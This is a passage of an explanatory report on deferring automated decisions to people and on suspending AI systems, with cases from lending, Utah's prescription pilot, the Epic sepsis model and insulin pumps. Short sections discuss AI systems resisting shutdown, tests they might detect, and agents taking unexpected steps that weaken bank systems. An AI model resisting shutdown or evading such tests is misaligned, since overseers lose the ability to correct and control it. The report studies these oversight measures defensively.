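It is also easy to mistake the guarantee for a limit on the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. If 9,000 of 10,000 applicants would repay, the software may refuse up to 900 of those 9,000. If it refuses all 900, along with 500 of the 1,000 who would default, 64% of the people it refuses are good payers, yet it has kept within both limits. Lenders who care about the accuracy of refusals need a different guarantee. The method also doesn't account for costs, or for whether the loan officer is any better than the software at deciding the cases it hands over.

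### Learning to defer

A rule based only on the model's uncertainty will pass on cases that a person finds just as hard. A method called learning to defer also estimates how well the person would do. It requires records of past cases that include the data the software had, the reviewer's decision and the outcome.

If two loan applicants each have a 30% risk of default, automatically refusing either one loses the lender $700 on average. The first applicant is self-employed and has sent bank statements that the model can't process. Past reviews of such files cut the loss by 70%, so a review costs $250 plus the remaining $210 loss, or $460. The second has almost no financial history, so a reviewer would have no extra information. Reviews of those files cut the loss by only 10%, so a review costs $250 plus $630, or $880. The lender should send the first application to a reviewer and let the software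 refuse the second, whereas Chow's rule with an average reviewer would send both to review.

That answer is efficient, but the second applicant could fairly object that people with thin credit files would get no human attention because nobody had yet found a way to assess them.

The extra data is hard to collect. Reviewers' past decisions mostly cover cases that somebody chose to send them, and estimates based on those decisions go out of date when experienced staff leave. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a training method that approaches the best possible division of cases as the data grows, but a lender with only 500 reviewed files can't rely on that result.

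| Rule | What it needs | When a person decides | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | A score | The likelier answer is below a chosen probability | None |
| Chow's rule | Correct probabilities, and the costs of errors and reviews | A review costs less on average than the best automatic decision | Lowest average cost, if the probabilities and costs are right |
| Conformal sets | Scores, and past cases with known outcomes | The set does not contain exactly one outcome | A maximum error rate, if new cases resemble old ones |
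| Learning to defer | Past cases with outcomes and reviewers' decisions | The reviewer would probably do better, after paying for the review | Approaches the best division of cases with enough data |

### Deferral in breast screening

Mammography suits these rules because many screening programs already have two radiologists read every scan. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested a simple form of learning to defer, called CoDoC, on past cases. CoDoC compares an AI system's scores with doctors' opinions and confirmed diagnoses, finds the ranges of scores in which the doctors were right more often than the AI, and defers to a doctor in those ranges. On records from UK screening, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers while missing no more cancers, and it would have cut the doctors' workload by 66%. But no radiologist worked under the rule, and someone who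 reads only the difficult scans may perform differently from someone who sees the full mix.

A Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women tested handover in a working screening program. Software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Gommers and colleagues, who published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, found that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload.

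This is much stronger evidence than CoDoC's, but it supports a cautious kind of handover, in which a radiologist read every scan and the software determined only whether a second radiologist should read it too. The radiologists also saw the software's risk score and its marks on suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the marks from the benefit of choosing how many radiologists read each scan.

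### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's trial with Doctronic is meant to go further by sending most renewals to the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them first. The approved medicines fall into nine groups and range from vitamin D to blood thinners such as apixaban. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement has both exact and vague rules for passing cases to a doctor. A case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah if the prescription network shows a newer dose or schedule than the patient's label. Cases also go to a doctor when their complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement doesn't state. Every AI renewal is marked as such, so pharmacists can recognize one when deciding whether to query it. If the software can't confirm who the patient is or read the prescription,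 it doesn't pass the case to a doctor. It shows an apology and an email address for technical support, which is little help to a patient who is about to run out of medicine.

Utah published five months of results in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a person. Doctors then reviewed both groups. The percentages convert to the following numbers per 1,000 cases.

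| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65: wanted more information, such as a blood test |
| Software handed the case over (280) | 193 | 87: called the handover too cautious |

Doctors thus thought 258 cases needed a closer look, and the software had handed over 193 of them, or 75%. Doctronic prefers a more favorable figure. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that a second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had questioned, and that in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. By that count, the software missed about 22 cases and caught 90%. But because the second doctor reviewed only the renewals the first had questioned, this procedure could raise the agreement rate but never lower it.

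Both figures are also limited because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. Patients taking thyroid tablets such as levothyroxine need regular blood tests, but researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that the software has access to a patient's results or a doctor's notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) had already discussed whether to make access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot. The American College of Physicians objects more generally that agreement rates do not by themselves show that the software is safe without supervision. On this evidence, the objection is right, because a doctor and a program that are missing the same blood test can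 agree and both be wrong.

The 87 needless handovers create pressure to hand over fewer cases. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. TechTarget reports that the state welcomes overcaution in a new system and thinks nobody should rush to reduce it. A looser threshold would probably reduce the 87 and increase the 65, and patients are worse off in both kinds of case. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned that vendors may be able to change an AI tool significantly after it is adopted, with less scrutiny than it received at the start.

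The state turned down the medical licensing board's request for a halt on the grounds that a physician reviews every refill in the first phase (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That reason applies only until the first phase ends. The agreement still requires a recheck of every renewal in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare describes a plan to sample only 10% of cases.

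The first phase may last a long time. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the software has to renew at least 250 prescriptions in each of the nine groups, or 2,250 in all, to leave this phase. Fewer than 600 requests were completed in the first nine months. At that pace, the phase would take almost three years even if requests were spread evenly across the groups.

The latest data also include 13 renewals in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the software on safety grounds. If the doctors reviewed all of the nearly 600 completed requests, these 13 are slightly more than 2% of the total. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its figures for the state. The original 12-month agreement ended in October but allowed one extension of up to a year, and Nonalgorithmic described the service as still open in mid-November.

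Utah's newer pilot, for acne, starts with lower-risk prescriptions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the software can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves prescriptions before the software issues them. For the next 500, a doctor reviews prescriptions daily after they are issued. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

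### Unequal accuracy and unequal waiting

Passing the least certain cases to a person usually makes the remaining automatic decisions more accurate overall, but one group may not share in the improvement. Suppose a lender's model decides 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and the lender then starts passing to a person the 200 in each group about which the model is least confident. The remaining 800 decisions may become more accurate for one group but not for the other.

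| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in all 1,000 cases | 100 | 200 |
| Accuracy before handover | 90% | 80% |
| Errors among the 200 handed over | 60 | 40 |
| Errors among the other 800 | 40 | 160 |
| Accuracy of the automatic decisions | 95% | 80% |

Overall accuracy rises from 85% to 87.5%, but the gap between the groups widens from 10 points to 15. Low confidence is a good sign of an error in group A, but in group B the model is wrong as often when it is confident as when it is not, perhaps because it learned from few such applicants. Handing over group B's low-confidence cases therefore removes no more errors than handing over cases at random. If the 200 cases handed over from group B included only 20 errors, the accuracy of the group's automatic decisions would fall to 77.5%.

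The lender will notice this only if it measures accuracy separately for each group, using only the cases that the software keeps. It can also build conformal sets separately for each group, which gives each group its own guarantee. The software will then pass more cases to a person from groups whose scores are less informative, and a small group may have too few past defaulters to set the limits.

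Groups whose cases are handed over more often wait longer on average. Suppose the lender hands over 10% of applicants with long credit histories and 40% of recent immigrants, who have short ones, and that a review takes three working days while the software takes minutes. If the lender approves 70% of both groups, the selection ratio is 1.0 and its monitor detects no problem. But the immigrants were four times as likely to wait three days, and some have lost the car or flat they wanted to pay for.

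Equalizing the handover rates would be a poor remedy because the lender would have to send simple cases from one group to a person or leave difficult cases from the other to the software. But a recent immigrant may need a loan officer who can accept rent receipts as evidence. The lender can address the delay directly by setting a time limit on reviews and recording waiting times by group. Utah's pilot began with core safety measures, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy planned to examine effects on particular groups of patients later.

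### Changing a decision to close a gap

Fairness shields also act on single cases. These programs reverse some decisions to keep the gap between groups within a limit, and they can reverse a decision even when the case isn't doubtful. Suppose ten people from each group apply for a loan during a period, and the gap in approval rates at the end can be at most 20 percentage points. After nine applicants from each group, the lender has approved six in group A and three in group B. Group B can finish with at most four approvals, so group A can finish with at most six. The shield therefore has to refuse the tenth applicant from group A, however good the application.

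That applicant has a strong complaint, because the refusal depends on what happened to 18 strangers and on the order in which they applied. In defense of shields, every credit score judges people by how similar people behaved in the past, and an uncorrected model's bias also harms individuals, though they don't know it. But the correction may not reach the people whom the model wronged. A reliable borrower from group B who applied third and was refused still has no loan. If the shield approves a later applicant from that group who can't afford the debt, it closes the gap without making anyone better off.

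A gentler design would send group B's refusals to a loan officer when that group's approval rate falls too far below group A's. The officer would start with those closest to approval and look for applicants the model underrated. Group A's approvals would stand, so nobody would lose a loan to balance the figures. The lender would give up the shield's guarantee, since the officer may find that most of the refusals were right. It would also have to keep the reviews quick, because only group B would be waiting for them.

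## Suspending the whole system

Loan officers and doctors can correct only the cases that reach them. If the software makes the same mistake in every ordinary case, as when the hypothetical lender's model treats monthly incomes as annual, someone has to suspend the whole system.

### Five operating modes

A suspension can be partial. From most to least automated, a system can run fully automated, with restricted scope (deciding for only some sites, products or groups), as advice only, in shadow mode, or not at all. An organization can step down one mode at a time or go straight to the mode that fits the fault.

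| Move to | When | Cases in progress | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted scope | The fault affects one identifiable group, such as renewals of blood thinners | Pending cases in that group go to staff, and the rest continue | The definition of the group and every case moved |
| Advice only | Accuracy is in doubt, but the output still helps staff | Decisions that have not taken effect become suggestions | The suggestion, the staff decision and the reason for any difference |
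| Shadow mode | The output could mislead staff, or a coming change may upset the model | Staff decide without seeing the output | The hidden output beside the staff decision |
| Off | Running the software is itself dangerous, as after a security breach | Staff start again from the original documents | The last decision, and a copy of the model, its settings and its recent inputs |

Each log entry should also give the time, the evidence, and the person or rule behind the change.

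Switching the model to advice-only mode can leave much of the harm in place. A loan officer who has relied on the model for a year may refuse an applicant after seeing a 38% default risk, even though the figure comes from a misread income. Shadow mode, which hides the output from staff, is safer when the output is likely to mislead.

Suspending the system also doesn't undo earlier decisions. Suppose a fault in the hypothetical clinic's software begins on Tuesday and the clinic suspends renewals on Thursday. It can cancel renewals that have not reached the pharmacy and ask pharmacists to hold uncollected ones, but it has to telephone patients who already have the tablets. The clinic and the lender both need a log that lets them find every decision made since the system was last known to be working correctly.

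Some suspensions can be planned. In their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Its predictions suddenly got worse when the data management software changed, because the new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. A hospital that knows the date of such a change can put its models in shadow mode beforehand.

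### The Epic sepsis model at the University of Michigan

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The University of Michigan's hospital set the alert threshold at 6.

In spring 2020 the hospital's nurses reported that alerts had risen to a level that felt "untenable", according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital's AI committee switched the alerts off in April, three to four weeks after the first Covid patient arrived. The staff who received the alerts noticed the problem. As far as the published accounts show, no preset stopping condition triggered the suspension.

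*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later checked the nurses' impression against data from four health systems. Between the three weeks before each system's first Covid case and the three weeks after, alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

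It is less clear whether the model was malfunctioning. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls the alerts spurious and explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. But Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average.

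The missing surgical patients can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of them would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the rate only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients), not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day came from new or sicker patients, and it is not possible to tell from the counts how many of those alerts were correct. The committee had grounds to act whether or not they were correct, since nurses have time to respond to only so many alerts. The cause matters more for choosing a repair, because a better model would reduce false alerts, but responding to more true alerts takes more staff.

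The model also missed most sepsis cases, a worse fault that the nurses' complaints did not reveal. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, before the pandemic. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, of which about 12% involved sepsis. It scored 0.63 for ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

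Epic had reported much better results. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the Michigan team did not think Epic's analysis was wrong but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone.

The hospital suspended the model because it produced too many alerts, although the model had been missing two-thirds of sepsis cases well before then. Nurses notice needless alerts because they interrupt their work, but they get no alert when the model misses a case. A hospital that relies on staff reports will therefore tend to suspend a model that produces too many alerts sooner than one that misses cases.

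The suspension was temporary, though Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the committee had decided to "decommission" the model. Michigan was using the original version for live alerts again before it adopted version 2 in late 2024, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The original then ran in shadow mode, which let the researchers compare the two versions on the same patients. Across four health systems, version 2 scored 0.82 to 0.92 for ranking, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

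Michigan's decision protected only its own patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers two county emergency departments that still used the original version in 2023. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases there within a six-hour window, and the median warning came at onset. More than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

Hospitals cannot copy one another's limits without checking them against their own data. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with version 2, Michigan would need to alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. The right limit also depends on how a hospital measures the model's performance. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that version 2 scored 0.86 when they judged it once per patient and 0.62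 when they judged every prediction separately. A hospital that suspends the model whenever it scores below 0.75 would therefore suspend it only if it judged every prediction separately.

### A suspension in mortgage lending

There seems to be no public account of a lender switching off a whole credit model because it had become inaccurate or unfair, but some may have done so. About a third of the banks in the Bank of England's 2020 survey said Covid had hurt their models, and a bank has little reason to announce that it has stopped using one.

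In the closest documented case, a company suspended one part of a larger system. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from US lenders, runs Desktop Underwriter, software that assesses mortgage applications. One of its services checks an applicant's job against a data vendor's report so that the lender needs no further proof. On Friday, May 1, 2020, Fannie Mae announced that it would suspend this check the following Monday because of Covid's effect on employment (Fannie Mae's *DU Validation Service Release Notes* (2020)). An applicant listed as employed in the vendor's records might have since lost the job.

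Lenders had to confirm employment themselves, usually in the ten business days before the borrower signed the loan. The automated checks of income and assets stayed on. If a lender learned that a borrower had lost a job, it had to remove that income from the application and resubmit it.

The suspension applied only to files created from May 4 onward. This spared lenders from reworking applications, but it left some borrowers with an automated job check from before the suspension. Each check carried a date by which the loan had to close, which limited how old the check could be at closing.

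Fannie Mae also suspended the liability relief that came with the automated employment check, according to its *Lender Letter LL-2020-03* (2020). Lenders had to verify employment themselves and were responsible if the information proved wrong. The check returned in September 2021, about 16 months later, according to Newrez's *Bulletin 2021-089 Fannie Mae Desktop Underwriter Release Notes (DU Version 11.0)* (2021).

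Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's main competitor, gave no sign of a similar step for its risk models. When asked about changing them in April 2020, it said that it reviews them continually (*COVID-19 Selling Related Frequently Asked Questions*, 2020).

### Designing the stop

The stop should be separate from the model and outside the vendor's control. The clinic could place a gate between the software and the pharmacy that blocks all renewals while closed. A stop that was only a setting inside the software might fail when the software did, and if only the vendor could change that setting, the clinic might have to wait for technical support on a weekend. The gate should also close when the monitor stops sending a regular signal that it is working, because a crashed monitor raises no alarms and staff could take that to mean there are no problems.

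Once the system is suspended, it should stay suspended until a named person restarts it. Suppose the lender's selection ratio falls to 0.68 and the software stops refusing applicants. Staff take over those decisions, and the ratio recovers to 0.90. A monitor that restarts the model whenever the ratio recovers would bring the fault back, and the system could switch on and off for weeks.

The organization also needs to be able to suspend one site, product or group. If blood thinners make up 3% of the clinic's renewals and the only control stops every renewal, the medical director must disrupt the other 97% to deal with a suspected fault, and may put off the decision. The gate must be able to identify the group from the record. For example, it can identify patients on apixaban, but it can't identify frail patients unless someone has recorded their frailty.

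Stopping one program may leave others acting on its results. The lender's marketing software might use last week's scores to send preapproved offers, or an overnight job might process decisions that the model had already queued. Fannie Mae's *DU Validation Service Integration Impact Memo* (2020), a separate notice to lenders, addressed this problem. It warned that systems reading the software's findings might need updates, and showed which message would be removed and what would replace it. Without an update, a lender's program that waited for the old "employment validated" message could have stalled or skipped the new check. After a stop, staff can submit a test application to confirm that no part of the system still issues an automated decision.

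A stop that is easy to trigger is also easy to abuse. A rival or fraudster who wants the lender's software shut down might send the 30 weak applications from one broker that could set off the car loan alarm. To guard against this, the lender can count only applicants with verified identities and limit how much any one source contributes to the total. It should be more reluctant to add confirmation steps for its own staff, since these also delay a real emergency stop. Requiring a second person to approve the restart is usually a better safeguard, because it prevents one person from restarting the system by mistake, although a mistaken stop will still cause some delay.

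Regular drills test whether these measures work. Every few months the clinic could close the gate for one site during a quiet hour and measure how long automated renewals take to stop, how many cases reach staff, and how long patients wait. The drill may reveal an expired password, or a program nobody listed as dependent on the model. Most of these measures are ordinary safety engineering, but there seems to be little published evidence on how well they work for loans or prescriptions.

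### Agents with several accounts

An agent is harder to stop than a scoring model because it acts through other systems. Imagine that the lender's agent collects documents by email, orders credit reports and instructs the bank to pay out loans. Closing a gate on loan decisions would leave its email account and payment access working. The lender would have to stop it in roughly this order:

1. Block payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.
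2. Withdraw the agent's access to every account, including sessions that are already open, since a new password may not end them.
3. Cancel its scheduled tasks and stop any other agents it has started.
4. Check the logs of each outside system for further activity, without relying on the agent's own report.
5. List the unfinished tasks, such as a loan that the bank has paid but the lender has not recorded.

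A lender can withdraw all of the agent's access only if it has kept a complete list of the agent's accounts. Giving the agent its own accounts, separate from employees' accounts, makes the list easier to keep and lets the lender withdraw the agent's access without locking out staff.

Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, argues that an agent pursuing its assigned goal may take an unexpected step that creates a weakness in a bank's systems, and that the problem can get worse if the agent continues. Because the loan decisions may look normal throughout, the lender should also watch for actions such as opening a new account or changing someone's permissions, and treat a single one as grounds for suspension.

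Stopping the agent does not undo its changes. Digital Health Insights' *When the digital teammate goes rogue* (2026) recommends that hospitals keep backups that nobody can alter, so they can restore earlier data after unsanctioned use of AI. Restoring a backup can be dangerous in a clinic because it would also erase correct entries made since the backup, such as an allergy a nurse recorded that morning.

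### Automatic and human-triggered stops

An automatic stop is most useful when the fault is obvious and nobody is at work. Suppose the lender's income data breaks at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The lender receives about 14 applications an hour, so a monitor that suspends automated decisions within an hour limits the fault to about 14 people. If nobody looks at the figures until 9 a.m. on Monday, the model will already have decided about 860 applications.

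People do better than a program when a signal could have several causes. A credit manager can find out that 30 refusals came from one broker, while a program that counts refusals will stop the model. People can also act before the monitored figures change. Fannie Mae suspended its job check because unemployment was rising, without waiting for loans to go bad.

The sepsis alerts show the benefit and the risk of an automatic stop. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert stayed at 9–10% for eight weeks before the first Covid case, then rose to 11%, 15% and 21% in successive weeks. The share would have crossed a weekly limit of 12%, chosen with hindsight, up to a week before Michigan acted. But an automatic stop would have removed the warnings just as sicker patients were filling the wards, without anyone checking whether the alerts were right. An automatic call to the committee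 would have gained the same time with less risk.

Manual and automatic stops also differ in who is responsible for them. When a person stops the system, the lender can log who did it and why, but someone who expects to be blamed for lost business may hesitate. An automatic stop avoids that hesitation, but whoever set the limit, perhaps years earlier, is then responsible. The lender should record that person's name and reasons, and have somebody reapprove the limit each year.

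In a reasonable arrangement, the monitor automatically takes less disruptive steps, such as restricting the system's scope, and shuts the system down only for severe and unambiguous faults. Staff can stop the system at any time, and only they can restart it.

### The "big red button" argument

All of these stops depend on a person or program detecting the problem. In *The "big red button" is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz make this their main argument against relying on emergency switches. They were responding to proposals to keep an AI system from resisting shutdown. One proposal changes how the system learns, so that being interrupted does not teach it to avoid interruption. Another diverts the system into a simulated world, where it keeps running without detecting the change and its actions affect nobody.

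Arnold and Scheutz accept for the sake of argument that such buttons work, but object that the proposals don't explain how anyone would know when to press one. An operator who waits for bad behavior has already let some harm through, and acting earlier requires a way to see the harm coming. They conclude that a button should be "just one form of back-up".

They propose a separate layer of software, which they call an ethical core, to test the system throughout its working life:

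1. At unpredictable times, the core copies the running system and connects the copy to a simulation that matches its current surroundings.
2. It gives the copy an ethically difficult situation with a known right answer, while the original goes on working.
3. If the copy passes, the core discards it.
4. If the copy fails, the core shuts down both, first bringing the original to a safe state.

The system must not be able to recognize a test. Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and cut their emissions during them. The method also works only if it is easier to write a difficult situation with a known answer than to work out the answer when faced with that situation.

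The clinic could use a version of this at little cost by copying its renewal software every night and testing the copy on 500 invented patients, some of whom have just started a drug that interacts with their usual medicine. A wrong approval would reveal the fault before it injured anyone. Shutting down every renewal after one failure, as the ethical core would, seems excessive when the clinic could suspend only the medicine involved. CSIRO's design leaves more room for judgment. It suggests pairing the switch with a simulation that alerts the user, who then decides whether to turn the AI off.

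The lender could submit pairs of invented applicants who differ only in age. This would expose a model that penalizes age directly. But test applications with correct annual incomes would pass even while the broken data feed caused the model to refuse real people. The tests also could not show that a recession had made the model's predictions too optimistic, because nobody knows whether an invented borrower would repay.

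Simulated tests of the sepsis model would have had a similar limit, because in March 2020 a hospital could have simulated only the kinds of patients it already understood, and the model might have passed. Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge that passing a test guarantees nothing, that realistic situations are hard to write, and that their method cannot yet judge harm that builds up slowly. They prefer systems with explicit rules that engineers can verify in advance, and offer the ethical core for systems whose inner workings are inaccessible.

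The complaint that suspension comes too late is stronger in medicine, where harm is harder to reverse. The clinic suspends renewals after one serious injury, which is too late for the injured patient. A late suspension still protects later patients and loan applicants. If the lender catches the income fault after a day instead of a week, about 2,000 fewer applicants have their income misread.

Michigan's experience supports the argument that detecting failures matters more than being able to switch a system off. The hospital could turn off the alerts once its committee decided to, but nothing comparable prompted it to act on the sepsis cases the model missed. Researchers found those cases by comparing the model's scores with patients' records. A hospital could make that comparison every few months to catch failures that nurses' complaints and tests with invented patients are unlikely to reveal.

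## What replaces the automated decision, and how it is restarted

When the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts, its staff had to recognize sepsis without them. The model missed most cases, but it had flagged some patients whom clinicians had not treated in time, and clinicians got no alert about any similar patients in April 2020. Suspending software can therefore also harm people. They are harder to find than those harmed by faulty software, because the log contains no wrong decision about them.

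An organization may also be unwilling to stop its software if it has no substitute. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, argue that if managers will not disable a failing model because essential work would halt, the kill switch "exists only on paper". Their employer, Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals. About 72% named either kill switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared.

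### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Suitable when | Whom it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Enough trained people can start within hours | People at the back of the queue |
| Older, simpler model | The fault is in the new model and not in the data that both use | Groups for whom the older model was less accurate |
| Fixed rule | A few facts settle most cases | People with unusual circumstances |
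| Approving by default | A wrong approval is cheap or easy to reverse | Borrowers who cannot repay, patients who needed a check |
| Refusing by default | A wrong approval could be disastrous and a refusal does little harm | Everyone who qualified |
| Waiting | Delay costs little and a repair is close | Anyone with a deadline |

An older model can be restored quickly, but it may have the same problem. The invented lender's previous model, for example, would also misread monthly incomes as annual. Approving everyone is expensive. If 15% of applicants would default, the lender would lose an average of $200 a loan, or about $67,000 a day, and more once fraudsters learned that every application was approved.

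For a routine prescription renewal, the best fallback is usually a fixed rule, such as the seven-day emergency supply for patients without a new interacting drug. Requests to renew blood thinners should go straight to a doctor, since a wrong or missed tablet can cause serious harm.

Urgent treatment decisions need a clinician following a written protocol, because delaying or refusing treatment can be fatal. A small loan can usually wait a day. After that, the lender could bring back an older model with a lower maximum loan, if the data is sound. Mortgages take weeks anyway, so staff can decide them, starting with buyers who are about to complete a purchase. Fannie Mae left the work to lenders' staff when it suspended its automated check of borrowers' employment. Legal deadlines for credit decisions limit how long a lender can hold applications.

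### When the queue costs more than the fault

Suppose a faulty system decides 1,000 cases a day and gets 60 wrong. Staff can decide 200 a day and get 6 wrong. Each case that waits a day does as much harm, on average, as 0.05 errors. If the organization suspends the system, 800 cases are still waiting at the end of the first day and 1,600 at the end of the second. The daily costs, measured in errors, are

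Day 1: 6 + 800 × 0.05 = 46

Day 2: 6 + 1,600 × 0.05 = 86

On the first day, suspending the faulty software is better than accepting its 60 errors, but on the second day it is worse. A third option is for staff to decide 200 cases a day while the software decides the other 800, which produces 6 + 48 = 54 errors a day and no queue. The table shows the total harm from each option, assuming the repaired software clears any queue at once with hardly any errors.

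| Days until repair | Leave the software running | Suspend it | Staff take 200 cases a day, software the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 46 | 54 |
| 2 | 120 | 132 | 108 |
| 3 | 180 | 258 | 162 |

The right choice depends on how long the repair will take, which managers have to estimate at the start. Switching partway through the repair is worse than keeping to any one of these options. If managers suspend the system for a day and then restart it with the fault still there, it decides 1,800 cases on the second day and gets 108 wrong, which brings the two-day total to 154.

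Whether a suspension is worthwhile also depends on how many cases staff can decide each day. They would have to decide more than 333 cases a day for a two-day suspension to be better than leaving the software running, and more than 571 a day for a three-day suspension.

The order in which staff handle cases also matters. Suppose 200 urgent cases arrive each day, and delaying all 1,000 cases by a day does as much harm as 50 errors, with the urgent cases accounting for 34 of the 50. If staff take the urgent cases first, suspension does as much harm as 22 errors on the first day and 38 on the second, and a suspension of up to five days does less harm than leaving the software running.

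The calculation gives all errors equal weight, so the decision should not rest on it when some errors could kill. If the 60 errors include overdoses, the clinic should stop those renewals immediately, even if patients then wait much longer for vitamin D. A lender should likewise stop its automated decisions immediately if nearly all the errors affect one group of borrowers, because that is unfair even when the total is low.

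### How insulin pumps fall back

Automated insulin delivery has the best-developed fallbacks in either sector, because a patient cannot safely go without insulin while waiting for someone to take over. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the background dose, called the basal rate, every few minutes. Too much insulin can cause seizures or death within hours, and too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood.

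According to Insulet's user guide for the Omnipod 5 insulin pump, the pump falls back to a limited state after 20 minutes without a glucose reading. Every five minutes, it compares the preset basal rate for that time of day with a rate calculated from the patient's recent insulin use, and delivers the lower one. If the algorithm had paused insulin because glucose was low, the pause can continue, but the pump resumes delivery after an hour without readings, which avoids the danger of a permanent stop.

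The home screen shows "Limited" during this time. An alarm sounds after an hour without readings and repeats every 15 minutes until the user acknowledges it, then sounds hourly until the readings return. Once they do, the pump resumes full automation by itself. An automatic restart is reasonable here, unlike at the lender, because the cause was a missing signal, which has been restored.

Omnipod also raises an alarm and enters the limited state if it has paused insulin, or delivered the maximum, and glucose has barely responded. The sensor may be wrong, or the tube under the skin may have come loose. Newer versions wait for the user to acknowledge the alarm, while older ones require at least five minutes in manual mode.

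Other pumps use different limits. Without sensor readings, the MiniMed 780G doses from past insulin use for up to four hours before leaving automatic mode, and it may require a fingerstick glucose reading before it resumes, according to MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard™ feature*. The older 770G allows only 90 minutes on its safe basal rate. If an alarm resets the 770G, the user has to turn automation back on and wait through a five-hour warm-up, according to Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard™ Auto Mode*.

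A preset fallback works only if the preset is right. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* warns that a badly set basal rate can expose patients to persistently high or low glucose when automation fails. Omnipod's choice of the lower rate protects patients whose preset is too high, but not those whose preset is too low. A patient who has relied on automation for two years may never have noticed that the preset is out of date. A lender's old model or a clinic's emergency rule can also become outdated.

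Users also need an accurate description of the fallback. A leaflet for families from Royal United Hospitals Bath (2025) says that if the Omnipod's sensor stops, the pump switches to manual mode and delivers the preset rate. Insulet says the dose may be lower. The leaflet's main message, that insulin continues and families need not go back to injection pens, is still useful. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* requires that patients be able to see clearly whether automation is working.

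Automated insulin pumps routinely leave automatic mode. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* found 0.9 exits per user per week among 4,120 users, and the pump triggered 0.4 of these. The trial in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* recorded 1.2 exits per person per week, about a quarter of them overnight. It recorded no ketoacidosis in more than 20,000 days of use, which is reassuring, but participants had close support from researchers. Interruptions and upkeep can also lead people to stop using automation. According to *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, up to a third of the users of one first-generation system gave up its algorithm within three to six months, partly out of frustration with the technology.

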